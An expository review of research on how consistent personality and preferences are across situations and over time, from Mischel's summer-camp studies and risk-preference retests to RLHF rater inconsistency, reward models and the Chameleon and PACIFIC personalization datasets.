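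Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall, the playground or woodwork. The camp team wanted to know which features of a situation mattered to the children. They asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular children, and noted the conditions that people added without prompting, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two most prominent features were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The team used these to choose five situations: another child teasing or threatening the child, another child making a friendly approach, an adult praising the child, an adult giving a warning, and an adult imposing a time-out.

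For each behaviour, the researchers measured how far a child stood above or below what was normal in that situation. This removed differences common to children in general, such as getting angrier when teased than when praised. They then divided each child's encounters into two samples, calculated a profile of five scores from each, and correlated the two profiles. If children had only an overall level of aggression plus random variation, the profiles would match in shape only by chance, and the correlations would average zero.

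They did not. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, and less aggressive than others when another child made a friendly approach. This pattern came back in the second sample with a correlation of .89. Child 28 was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches, and not especially so when warned, with a correlation of .49. The averages over all children were lower:

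| Behaviour | All five situations | The three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |

All the averages for five situations were significantly different from zero. For the three unpleasant situations alone, the averages for whining and prosocial talk were not. The children's aggression and compliance still followed stable patterns in those three situations, so the children responded differently to a taunt, a warning and a time-out, and these differences varied from child to child.

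A correlation between two such samples estimates how much of the pattern repeats, which was about half for verbal aggression and about a fifth for prosocial talk. The rest was noise, and Mischel says that much of the variation between situations is random. The evidence also comes from children who were at the camp because of their behaviour, and aggression gave the clearest result. This is weak evidence that patterns are as strong in every kind of behaviour or in adults generally.

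Mischel and Shoda explain the patterns with what they call a cognitive-affective personality system. It contains five kinds of mental unit:

- ways of categorizing people and events
- expectations and beliefs
- feelings
- goals and values
- skills and plans for controlling oneself

A feature of the situation activates some of these units, which activate or suppress others, until the person does something. For example, someone sensitive to rejection may see a partner's inattention as a slight, expect to be left, become anxious and then say something angry. At work, where nothing resembles a slight, the same person may be even-tempered. The connections between the units stay the same while the active thoughts and feelings change, so a stable system produces varying behaviour. Computer simulations of such a system generated both differences in average level and stable if-then patterns. The theory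 could therefore account for the findings, though other mechanisms might too.

The theory also offers an explanation for why people feel sure that their character is consistent. At Carleton College, Mischel and Peake had observed the conscientiousness of 63 students in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent did not keep their rank across situations any better than the others. Mischel and Shoda later reanalysed the data and found that these students did have more stable if-then patterns. Their average correlation was near .5, while the correlation for students who saw themselves as inconsistent was trivial. A student who never misses a class and never tidies his room may therefore be right to call himself consistent, because his behaviour in each situation is stable. The finding is best taken as suggestive, since it comes from a new analysis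 of old data on 63 students split into two groups.

### Large interactions that are hard to use

The camp study tested whether the patterns repeat. How much they contribute to behaviour is a question about variance, and Lakey's review, *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, collects estimates of the person, situation and interaction shares:

| What the researchers measured | Person | Situation | Interaction |
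|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in described situations, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Anxiety in therapy groups | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| Big Five traits, Dutch and Italian students | about 12% | about 12% | about 12% |
| Big Five traits, Dutch students | about 20% | about 12% | about 20% |
| How supportive other people seem | 27% | 7% | 62% |
| How good a leader someone seems | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Performance in a video game, measured objectively | 63% | 0% | 35% |

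The figures in the top row come from Endler and Hunt's work in the 1960s. Their participants rated how anxious they would be in situations such as starting a long car journey, giving a speech or receiving a summons from the police. The interaction between person and situation, where some people dread the speech and others the summons, accounted for more of the variance than the person and situation parts together.

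Many psychologists describe personality using five broad traits, called the Big Five, which are close to the traits in Fleeson's studies. In these two studies, the students' own patterns across situations mattered about as much as their general levels.

In the rest of the table, the "situation" is another person. Participants rated one another or played alongside one another, so the interaction is what is specific to a particular pair. The 62% for support therefore means that people largely disagree about who is supportive. It does not measure how differently they react to noise or a deadline. The results also depend on the type of measure. In the video game, the interaction accounted for 74% of the variance in players' ratings of their own performance, but 35% when researchers measured performance objectively. Where researchers recorded each combination only once, some of the variance they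 attributed to interaction must be error.

Lakey observes that research usually stops after a few studies report a very large person-situation interaction. He gives several reasons. A trait is one number per person, whereas an interaction is a profile of numbers across situations, with the person's average subtracted. Predicting the shape of that profile requires another profile across the same situations, so a score on an ordinary questionnaire cannot do it.

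Profiles also take a lot of data, since even ten people in ten situations make 100 combinations. Psychologists try to simplify by sorting people and situations into types, but the wrong types can hide the interaction. Researchers on depression, for example, predicted that dependent people would react worst to trouble in relationships and self-critical people to failures at work. Early results were promising, but later ones were inconsistent. Lakey uses simulated data to show how this could happen even if individual reactions differ enormously, because differences between people of the same type can cancel out in the type's average.

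It is also hard to predict how someone will react to a new situation. A researcher could estimate how much weight the person gives to each feature of a situation, then apply those weights to the new one. Lutz and Lakey took a step in this direction by giving people descriptions of more than 100 potential helpers and estimating how each person weighed the helpers' personality traits. But such a prediction depends on someone else's description of the new situation, which the person may see differently. When people rate the personality of the same acquaintance, agreement between them typically accounts for only about 30% of the variance. Many important situations are also unique to one person. Hardly anyone but a sibling has the same parents, so researchers can't tell how much of someone's reaction to their parents is peculiar to that person and how much anyone would share.

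Prediction has worked where people had already briefly experienced the situation. Gross and colleagues showed students short videos of several instructors at the start of a semester. The students' ratings predicted which instructors each student would find unusually effective in hour-long lectures weeks later. In another study, people's reactions to a brief conversation with a stranger predicted whether they would see that stranger as unusually supportive over the following weeks and months.

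### What newer studies change

In recent experience-sampling work, Bauditz and colleagues also found that people vary a great deal, but more of the variance lay between persons than Fleeson's comparisons imply. They report intraclass correlations for the Big Five in daily life ranging from .48 for extraversion to .58 for agreeableness, which means that roughly half the variance in how people said they were behaving lay between persons. The typical person therefore often, but not always, varies more than people differ from one another.

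The same figures mean that two randomly chosen reports from one person would correlate at about .5, well above the old limit of .30. This does not refute Mischel. The reports are self-ratings, so a person who habitually picks high numbers will look consistent. Participants also reported from their own lives, in which the same situations tend to recur, whereas Mischel's .30 applied to behaviour compared across different situations.

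The team also asked participants how they perceived their situations, and the intraclass correlations were only .11 to .25. These perceptions changed much more than participants' behaviour did. If stable situations fully explained stable behaviour, one would expect the situations to be at least as stable as the behaviour, so this result supports Fleeson and Law's conclusion with a different kind of evidence. It is weaker evidence than theirs because participants rated both their situations and themselves.

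In four studies with 671 participants in total, Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues had people rate their traits and then repeatedly report their states. The researchers distinguish *simple* consistency, the correlation between a person's states in different situations, from *residual* consistency, which remains after accounting for the person's traits. For example, two friends may be equally sociable in general, yet one is reliably livelier than her trait would suggest when she is with new people. Residual consistency separates this pattern from her general sociability, which simple consistency includes. Researchers can therefore use residual consistency to test for if-then patterns in everyday life, without the 167 hours of observation per person that the summer camp study required.

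### What a trait can predict

Fleeson declared the debate over in 2004, arguing that both sides had been right. Defenders of traits conceded that traits poorly predict what a person will do at a given moment, and situationists conceded that traits describe and predict a person's average behaviour very well.

How well a trait predicts behaviour depends on how the trait is measured. The correlation of .9 is between a person's average behaviour in one week and in another, so it applies to people whose behaviour researchers have already recorded many times. Questionnaire scores predict behaviour much less well. When Fleeson and Gallagher pooled 15 experience-sampling studies, questionnaire scores for extraversion correlated at .42 with people's average extraversion over the study, and at .18 with their extraversion on a single occasion.

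| Predictor | What it predicts | Correlation | Right about which of two people ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average behaviour in one week | Average behaviour in another week | about .9 | 86% |
| Extraversion questionnaire | Average extraversion | .42 | 64% |
| Extraversion questionnaire | Extraversion on one occasion | .18 | 56% |

The percentages again assume normal distributions. A trait is the right thing to know about a potential roommate, because the choice concerns the months ahead. A former roommate, who has seen many ordinary days, is a better source on this than a questionnaire. The same trait is little help in predicting whether the roommate will be talkative at breakfast tomorrow.

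Even a perfect questionnaire would be limited by how well a person's average predicts their behaviour on a single occasion. With the high intraclass correlations that Bauditz and colleagues found, that limit is about .7 to .75. It is lower where more of the variance lies within people, as in Fleeson's studies. To predict how the roommate will behave at breakfast, it would be better to ask how they have behaved at other breakfasts.

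## How far the same person's preferences repeat

Knowing how talkative or conscientious people are is not enough to tell what they want from an assistant. Giving them the same choice twice tests their preferences more directly. For example, if Ana picks the shorter of two responses in March, we can show her the same two in April and see whether she picks it again.

### Three reasons for a different answer

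If a user prefers one response in March and the other in April, the cause could be error. She may have misread one of the responses, or she may like them about equally and have picked almost at random. Her situation could also have changed, because she was hurried in March and isn't in April. Or her taste could have changed, perhaps because a month of studying statistics has made long explanations easier to follow. A developer should collect more observations if the cause is error, label each observation with its situation if the situation differed, and treat the old observations as out of date if her taste changed.

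The length of the gap between tests helps to distinguish slips from real changes in preference. Slips are as likely after five minutes as after five years, while real changes accumulate, so if agreement keeps falling as the gap grows, that suggests real change. Researchers can detect the effect of the situation only if they vary the situation or at least record it, which a plain retest does not require. A very short gap is a problem because people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

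Many retest studies report the correlation between people's first and second answers. This correlation would be 1 even if everyone wanted responses 50 words longer the second time, because their positions relative to each other would not have changed.

### Attitudes to risk

Psychologists and economists have done very large-scale retests of people's willingness to take risks. They measure it by asking people to describe themselves ("Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?"), by asking how often they do risky things such as smoking or gambling, or by giving them a task, usually with money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

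Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) used all three in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, and 109 of them repeated all the measures six months later. The newest meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), covers 358 measures and 579,114 people from surveys that questioned the same people more than once.

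| Kind of measure | Six-month retest correlation (Frey and colleagues) | Estimated reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of oneself | .68 | .61 |
| Frequency of risky activities | .65 | .60 |
| Tasks | .46 | .25 |

The second column comes from a model that separates error from lasting change:

correlation after *t* years = reliability × (1 − change × (1 − stability^*t*))

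Reliability is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. "Change" is the part of that share that can change over time, and "stability" is how much of that part remains after each year. If reliability were .60, change .40 and stability .80 (invented values), the correlation between two measurements would be .55 after one year and .39 after ten, and it would level off at .36. The model has no separate term for the situation. If Ana is hurried in one session and relaxed in the next, the resulting difference in her answers lowers the estimated reliability, just as an answer given by mistake would.

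The meta-analysis's reliability figures are lower than Frey and colleagues' six-month correlations, most clearly for tasks, even though removing lasting change should make them higher. Frey and colleagues retested only 109 people, so the true correlation for tasks could plausibly lie anywhere from .29 to .63. The larger meta-analysis is therefore the better guide.

People are more consistent over repeated tests in how they describe themselves than in what they choose. Frey and colleagues suggest that someone who describes their own attitude to risk thinks back over real episodes and tends to recall the same typical ones each time. The answer is therefore already a rough average, as with personality questionnaires. In a task, the person has to work out a response to one unfamiliar display, and small details of the display can affect that response. Bagaïni and colleagues add that laboratory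 tasks may be strong situations, which leave little room for individual tendencies, and that skill with numbers can influence the results.

The gap is even more striking because most self-descriptions in the meta-analysis consisted of a single question, while most tasks had many trials, which should have made the task results more repeatable. However, trials within one sitting share the same room, mood and instructions, and averaging the trials cannot remove their effects.

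People's self-descriptions are at least partly accurate, not merely a fixed and flattering picture that they repeat. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which self-descriptions correlated at about .5 with reports from people who knew the person, while tasks correlated with those reports at only about .1. They also checked whether the high correlations for self-descriptions arose because everyone gave much the same answers, and found that people differed about as much on these questions as on the tasks.

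What people say about themselves is also only loosely related to what they choose. In Frey and colleagues' data, self-descriptions and tasks correlated at .06 on average, and the tasks correlated with one another at only .08. A general factor extracted from all the measures had a retest correlation of .85 but explained little or none of people's behaviour in the tasks. In the meta-analysis, any two measures correlated at .17 on average. Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so noise is not the main reason the measures disagree.

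If answer length works the same way, Ana will answer "Do you like short answers?" more consistently than she picks between responses. That consistency would not make her answer better than her picks at predicting what she wants on Sunday. She would probably say yes every time because she would be thinking of her typical requests, nine in ten of which come from hurried mornings.

### Films and music

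When people rate the same films twice, their two ratings typically differ by 0.56 to 0.82 of a star, though developers of early recommender systems often treated a rating as a direct reading of taste. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate films again, used the second ratings to reduce the noise in the first, and found that recommendations became considerably more accurate. Because users are unlikely to rate a whole film collection twice, the researchers also measured how much recommendations improve when users repeat only some of their ratings.

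The method works well for mistaken ratings. It would do harm if a user gave a slow film two stars on a Friday night with friends and four on a Sunday alone, since both ratings could be right.

Music listeners reveal more about situations because they choose again many times a day. For *Modeling Music-Selection Behavior in Everyday Life* (2019), Greb, Steffens and Schlotz followed 119 people for ten days. A phone app prompted participants 14 times a day, and if they were listening to music, they reported their mood, their activity, who was with them, why they were listening and what the music was like. Excluding music that participants had not chosen themselves left 2,674 listening situations.

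Participants described the music on eight seven-point scales, such as slow to fast. On average, 16% of the variance lay between persons and 84% within them:

| What participants reported | Share of variance between persons |
|---|---|
| Peaceful to aggressive | 8% |
| Slow to fast | 10% |
| Sad to happy | 17% |
| Less to very rhythmic | 24% |
| Average of all eight musical characteristics | 16% |
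| Average of five kinds of reason for listening | 44% |

Greb and colleagues attribute the 84% to situations, which goes a little too far because the within-person part also includes careless ratings and each person's own reactions to situations. They did find evidence of both situational effects and these individual reactions. People chose faster music when they wanted to move or feel fitter, and the strength of this tendency varied, but its direction was the same for nearly everyone. When they wanted intellectual stimulation, people chose slower music on average, but about one person in nine would do the opposite if the estimated differences between people follow a bell curve. Of the 40 situational effects the researchers tested for such differences, 24 varied significantly between people. None of the Big Five personality traits helped predict the choices.

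An earlier study by the same team had asked people to recall three listening situations. Its results matched the daily reports on most scales, but the person share on the peaceful-to-aggressive scale was .32 for recalled situations and .09 for daily reports, and on the simple-to-complex scale it was .29 and .16. Greb and colleagues suspect that people who see themselves as connoisseurs remember the times they listened to complex music. Memory may therefore make self-descriptions more stable both by averaging real occasions, as Frey and colleagues propose, and by selecting occasions that fit a person's self-image.

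Two limits of the study matter when interpreting its low person share. All participants listened to music for at least two hours a day on most days, so they chose music for many different occasions. The scales also described how the music sounded but not its genre, so someone who plays only jazz, slow at night and fast at the gym, would look changeable even though their genre stays the same. Similarly, a user of an assistant might want a different response length every time but always the same language.

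### Preferences made in the asking

Error, situation and real change all presuppose a preference that exists before anyone asks about it. Half a century of experiments gives reason to doubt this. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had 261 male students choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give one of the pairs:

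- **Bet A:** a 97% chance to win $4, otherwise lose $1
- **Bet B:** a 31% chance to win $16, otherwise lose $1.50

Each bet pays a little under $4 on average. Students who chose the safer kind of bet often asked a higher price for the riskier one. They preferred the safer bet when choosing and the riskier one when setting prices, though the bets hadn't changed.

Slips don't explain the answers of the student whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards. He had chosen between a similar pair of bets three times and taken the safer one each time. He had also priced both bets three times, bidding 400 points for the safer one on every occasion and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. If Lichtenstein and Slovic had repeated only one of the methods, they would have found a stable preference, but his choices favoured the safer bet and his bids favoured the riskier one.

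Their explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the size of the prize influences the price most, whereas people who choose between two bets have no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again outside laboratory studies of students, in Las Vegas, both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that make it.

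Slovic (1995) concluded in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering. Theories of rational choice require equivalent ways of asking to produce the same order of options. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if the orders differ. On this view, Ana may have had no preferred length until she saw a long and a short response side by side. If she had scored each one separately out of 100, she might have ranked them the other way round, and even careful retesting would not show which order was the real one.

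A developer cannot avoid the difficulty by having a language model answer in the person's place, because the model's answers can also be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. The answers to the two kinds of question persistently disagreed, by amounts too large for any single set of values to explain.

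### Why some preferences are steadier

Slovic claims that people *often* construct preferences, which allows for preferences they already have. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for ten years doesn't need to work out whether they like it. People should construct preferences most often when the choice is new, the options are close or the question is abstract, as with a bet that has a 31% chance of winning $16.

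In the meta-analysis of risk, measures of smoking had the highest reliability, .91, while reports of ethical risk-taking had a reliability of only .18. Smokers smoke many times a day, but addiction also helps to keep the habit steady, which makes smoking a favourable example of stability. Ford and colleagues cite research on people who seem to prefer A to B, B to C and yet C to A. These circles occur mainly among options that the person values about equally, and serious ones are rare once researchers allow for random error in the answers.

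Preferences that people construct while making a decision may not last. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they decided, but the shifts had gone after a week in one experiment and after only 15 minutes in another. The shifts support Slovic, because people evidently adjusted their preferences to suit the decision. But the return to a baseline suggests that people also have steadier preferences.

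None of these studies compared the same people's familiar and unfamiliar choices directly, so the case for familiarity is plausible but indirect.

### The same model responses, judged twice

The people who supply training data for reward models seldom see the same response twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for repeats in PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people scored models' responses on a 100-point scale. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

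One person saw a user write "Hello" and a model offer to help, and scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion to report. They call the second a constructed preference, since the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Of 44 inconsistent scores for identical exchanges, they classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

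These counts describe only the inconsistencies, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for having scores far apart. They also inferred the cause largely from the content, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. PRISM does not record whether people were tired or in a hurry when they gave their scores, so an effect of the situation could easily be mistaken for a non-attitude.

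In a second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Such errors would not simply cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Part of that difference could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

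The evidence closest to everyday use of an assistant comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants took recent queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared pairs of responses, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Comparisons | Preferred the same response three days later |
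|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

Picking at random between two responses would give 50% agreement. Not every mismatch was a reversal, because participants could also answer "about the same". The sample is small, and chance alone could produce the difference between slight and strong preferences, though it is in the expected direction.

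Still, a 68% rate of self-agreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict users' choices. Suppose that every comparison is a two-way choice and that people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. They would then agree with themselves in .80² + .20² = 68% of cases. A reward model that always predicted each user's usual favourite would be right about 80% of the time, or less often if some pairs are much harder than others. For strong preferences alone, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 85%. The researchers' own reward model, which they tested only on strong preferences, reached 72.8% accuracy.

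People can be much more consistent when they judge something other than what they like. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in the opposite order, no rating changed by more than one point. One point is a lenient margin on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that careless reading alone doesn't explain why people repeat their preferences so much less consistently.

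Nobody appears to have measured how often users make the same choice between the same responses in different situations. Measuring this would take a crossed design with repeats, in which many users judged the same pairs both when hurried and when studying. The three-day retest cannot replace such a study, because participants judged the responses in a paid research task both times. Some of the queries may have come from times when they were in a hurry, but that hurry had passed by the time they judged the responses.

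## Trait and state in what users write

An assistant usually knows its users only through what they write, and two datasets from early 2026 suggest opposite conclusions about how much this reveals. Chameleon, released in January, is the source of the estimate that only about a quarter of the variance in profiles inferred from Reddit posts lies between people. The paper introducing it concludes that AI systems should pay more attention to a user's current state. In February, *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced PACIFIC, which treats personality as a compact guide to what someone will want. The first view implies that an assistant should attend mostly to what Ana is doing, while the second implies that a few lines about her character would help it considerably.

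### Three posts per person

Chameleon contains 5,001 Reddit posts, three from each of 1,667 people. Each person's posts come from different subreddits, which are forums on particular subjects such as personal finance or depression.

The researchers scored every post on 26 scales, covering the Big Five, ten values such as security and achievement, five aspects of motivation, and attitudes to six kinds of risk. They used two methods. In the first, a text-analysis program called SEANCE compares the words in a post with dictionaries of psychologically meaningful terms. In the second, a language model picks out revealing phrases and then fills in psychological questionnaires as if it were the writer. Together the questionnaires have more than 140 questions, so the model has to infer the writer's attitudes to tradition and dangerous sports even from a post about credit card debt. The researchers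 put the two sets of scores on a common scale and averaged them.

They then calculated an ICC, the share of variance that lies between persons, for each scale. The average was .273 for the combined scores, .26 for SEANCE alone and .28 for the language model alone. They concluded that 72% to 74% of the variance lies within persons, and that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences do.

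### How much of the 74% is noise

The 74% within-person share covers every difference between one person's posts, including scoring errors. If a method scores a sarcastic post as anxious, the error adds to the 74%. Chameleon has only one post per person in each subreddit, so the researchers could not separate a change of state from a scoring error.

Such errors are probably common, because the two methods hardly agree. Their scores on the same scale correlated at only .06 on average, and at .12 at most. If the methods were equally accurate and their errors independent, about 6% of the variance in either set of scores would reflect something they both measure. Averaging the two sets would raise that share to about 11%.

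The researchers emphasize a higher figure, an average correlation of .71 between the two methods' full profiles of 26 scores for each post. But profiles can match this well even if neither method distinguishes between people, for example if both give nearly everyone a higher score for benevolence than for gambling.

The ICCs themselves may also be too high. Suppose the scores were pure noise with a variance of 1. An average of three such scores has a variance of 1/3, so people's averages would differ even if no trait existed. A researcher who used the variance of these averages as the between-person variance, without subtracting the part due to chance, would get

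ICC = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = .25

The 26 reported values all lie just above this floor, between .252 and .299. If the true person share is *p*, the uncorrected calculation gives (1 + 2*p*)/(4 − *p*), and solving for *p* shows what the reported values would mean:

| Reported ICC | Implied person share |
|---|---|
| .252 (neuroticism, the lowest) | 0.4% |
| .273 (average of all 26 scales) | 4% |
| .299 (universalism, the highest) | 8.5% |

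We infer that the researchers calculated the ICCs this way, without subtracting the variance due to chance. They name a standard random-effects model, which would normally subtract it. But they explain in their discussion of limitations that the variance of people's averages includes sampling error, which inflates the between-person estimates, so 26% is probably an upper bound.

Harry and Feng (2026), two of Chameleon's creators, support the inference in a later paper, *Personas Are Not People*. They calculated ICCs for SEANCE's Big Five scores, correcting for the noise in three-post averages. The mean was .013, compared with just under .02 from applying the formula above to SEANCE's original average of .26. The corrected estimate for neuroticism was slightly negative, which can happen when the true share is close to zero. The correction removes noise only from the person share, so the remaining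 99% still mixes real changes between situations with errors in scoring individual posts.

Two other results from Chameleon look less impressive when compared with chance. The researchers sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of people had posts of at least two types, and 50.7% had posts of three. Assigning six equally common types at random would give about 97% and 56%. They also subtracted each subreddit's average from the scores to check whether differences in the forums' writing styles explained the low ICCs. The average ICC fell only from .273 to .266, which they took as a sign of robustness, but it could not have fallen much further because the floor was .25. After correction, the person share fell from about 4% to about 3%.

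The scores contain information about the situation. By both methods, posts in a forum for people with suicidal thoughts scored higher on neuroticism and lower on competence than posts in a general forum, while posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. Some of these differences may reflect the subject more than the writer's state, since almost anyone who writes about depression will use sad words.

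A person share of a few per cent could mean that people have little stable character, or that one Reddit post, scored in this way, reveals little of it. Chameleon cannot distinguish between these explanations, but studies that used more text from each person favour the second.

### More text, more stability

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the personality traits of 1,214 Italian Facebook users, using a full year of posts for each rating and covering two consecutive years. GPT-4o's ratings for the two years correlated at .37 to .58, depending on the trait, and averaging the two models' ratings raised the range to .44 to .60. When the models rated the same year of posts, they agreed with each other at .53 to .78, far above the .06 between Chameleon's two methods. The researchers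 averaged ten runs for every rating because single runs of GPT-4o were less reliable, with an intraclass correlation as low as .64 for conscientiousness.

Language-based scores can be even more stable. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* cites work by Park and colleagues in which these scores for the Big Five traits correlated at .62 to .74 from one six-month period to the next. The paper treats 1,000 words per person as enough for an assessment.

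These results are compatible with a tiny person share in each post. The Facebook users made an average of 59 entries in the earlier year and 35 in the later one. Averages over that many entries would correlate between the years at about .37 if the person share were 1.3% per entry, and at about .65 if it were 4%. Marengo and colleagues' correlations fall within this range. The comparison is rough, because their models processed all the entries together and Facebook differs from Reddit. Still, averaging seems to have the same effect here as it had for Newcomb's campers.

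Stable ratings of a person can still be inaccurate. Even when Marengo and colleagues combined both models and both years, the ratings correlated at only .18 to .31 with people's own answers to a ten-item questionnaire. The questionnaire has two items per trait, which limits how high these correlations could go. Some of the stability may come from people posting about the same subjects every year.

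None of this research measured what people want from an assistant, so Chameleon gives a developer no reason to think Ana's tastes are unstable. Nor do the Facebook ratings show that a model could infer her preferred answer length from her posts.

### Playing a user is not the same as helping one

Chameleon also tested whether language models adapt to a user's psychological state. The researchers took six profiles from their data, such as a distressed, risk-averse person and a driven, assertive one. They put 127 questions to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, each time with one of the profiles or with none, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Adding a profile changed the answers by about 21% on average. The change was similar for every profile, from 19.4% to 21.9%, and the researchers concluded that the models are "state-blind".

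But the prompt told the model to answer as if it were the person in the profile. The researchers want an assistant to reassure anxious users and give confident users practical steps, and this test required neither. Given an anxious profile, a model that followed the prompt well would sound anxious itself, as Llama did when it played the distressed person and answered a question about military strength and peace.

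The result is weak even as a test of acting. Six answers can be equally far from the answer given without a profile and still differ from one another, just as six towns can lie 20 kilometres from a city in different directions. When profiles were compared directly, the two with the most similar answers had an average similarity of .833, where 1 means identical. The lowest similarity in the whole test was .781, between one profile and no profile. Answers under any two profiles therefore differed by at least three-quarters as much as answers in that comparison.

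A newer model's answers changed substantially with the state described to it. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play respondents to a survey about advertisements for a clinical trial. By chance, 479 simulated respondents answered both as someone currently wary of medical institutions and as someone with a different concern in mind. The model's ratings were 1.2 to 2.4 points lower in the wary state on a five-point scale, depending on the question. Because this was role-play, it doesn't show how well the model would help a wary user.

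Harry and Feng also had the model play Chameleon's users in the subreddits where those users had posted. When the prompt gave each user one fixed description, 91% of the variance in the simulated scores was between persons, compared with 1.3% in the real scores. When the prompt instead described a state that the subreddit might bring out, the share was 28.5%. Part of the gap between the simulated and real shares must come from noise, which makes up much of the real scores but little of the simulated ones. Neither kind of prompt captured how a particular user's reactions differed from those of similar people. The simulated and real differences correlated at less than .03 on average.

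They give a mathematical reason why fixed descriptions should fail at this. The interaction part of a simulated response has the form

interaction = g(description, situation) + random noise

Here *g* is whatever the language model does with its two inputs. If neither the description nor the choice of situation carries information about how this person's reactions differ from those of similar people, the simulated interaction cannot correlate with those differences, however long the description or capable the model.

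The proof depends on how someone wrote the description. Harry and Feng point out that their assumption fails if the description draws on the person's own behaviour in several situations. The descriptions "likes short answers" and "wants 150 words when hurried and 600 when studying" both stay fixed, but only the second contains Ana's if-then pattern.

### Identical answers, different scores

Chameleon's third test concerned reward models. The researchers had GPT-4o answer the 127 questions without any profile, and then asked three reward models to score these answers, with and without a profile of the user attached. They argued that an answer's quality does not depend on who asked, so its score should stay the same. It changed considerably:

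| Reward model | Smallest change for any profile | Largest change for any profile |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.31 | +0.77 |
| DeBERTa | −0.89 | −1.16 |
| Skywork | −1.02 | −1.12 |

The changes are in standard deviations. ArmoRM raised the score for every profile, and only its changes varied much between users. DeBERTa and Skywork lowered the score by about one standard deviation for all six profiles, so their scores seem to have depended mainly on the presence of a profile and hardly at all on its content. The researchers drew attention to the distressed user, whom they described as the most favoured by one model and the most penalized by another, but that penalty differed little from the penalties for the other five users.

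Also, the scores probably should have changed. If an anxious user needs reassurance, a generic answer serves that user less well, and a good reward model should score it lower. This follows from the researchers' own view that assistants should adapt to the user.

The test does not compare two responses to the same question, which is the comparison that matters most for training. If attaching Ana's profile lowers the score of every response by the same amount, the reward model will still rank the responses in the same order. The researchers scored one answer per question, so they could not see whether a profile changes which answer scores highest. Their result is a good reason not to compare raw scores between users with and without profiles, but it doesn't show that the models would rank worse answers above better ones for distressed people.

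### Personality as a shortcut

Zhao and colleagues built PACIFIC because language models often fail to apply preferences that a user mentioned earlier in a long conversation. They suggest that an assistant could rely on the user's personality instead, as people do when they guess what a friend would like without recalling everything the friend has said.

The PACIFIC dataset has 1,200 preference statements on 20 topics, such as cooking, personal finance and gifts. Each comes with a question and four answers, one of which fits the preference. In one example, the user enjoys live music only from a standing area close to the stage, a preference labelled as high extraversion. The user asks about tickets for a city music festival. The correct answer is a pass for the area in front of the stage, and the wrong ones are a grandstand seat, a cheap place in the upper levels and a quiet private lounge.

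In the tests, the model never sees the preference that gives away the answer. It sees other preferences and has to work out what this person would choose. Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of history:

| Model | No preferences | Five preferences reflecting mixed traits | Five reflecting the relevant trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.75% | 29.25% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.75% | 29.5% | 88.75% |
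| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 63.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 61.5% | 99.25% |

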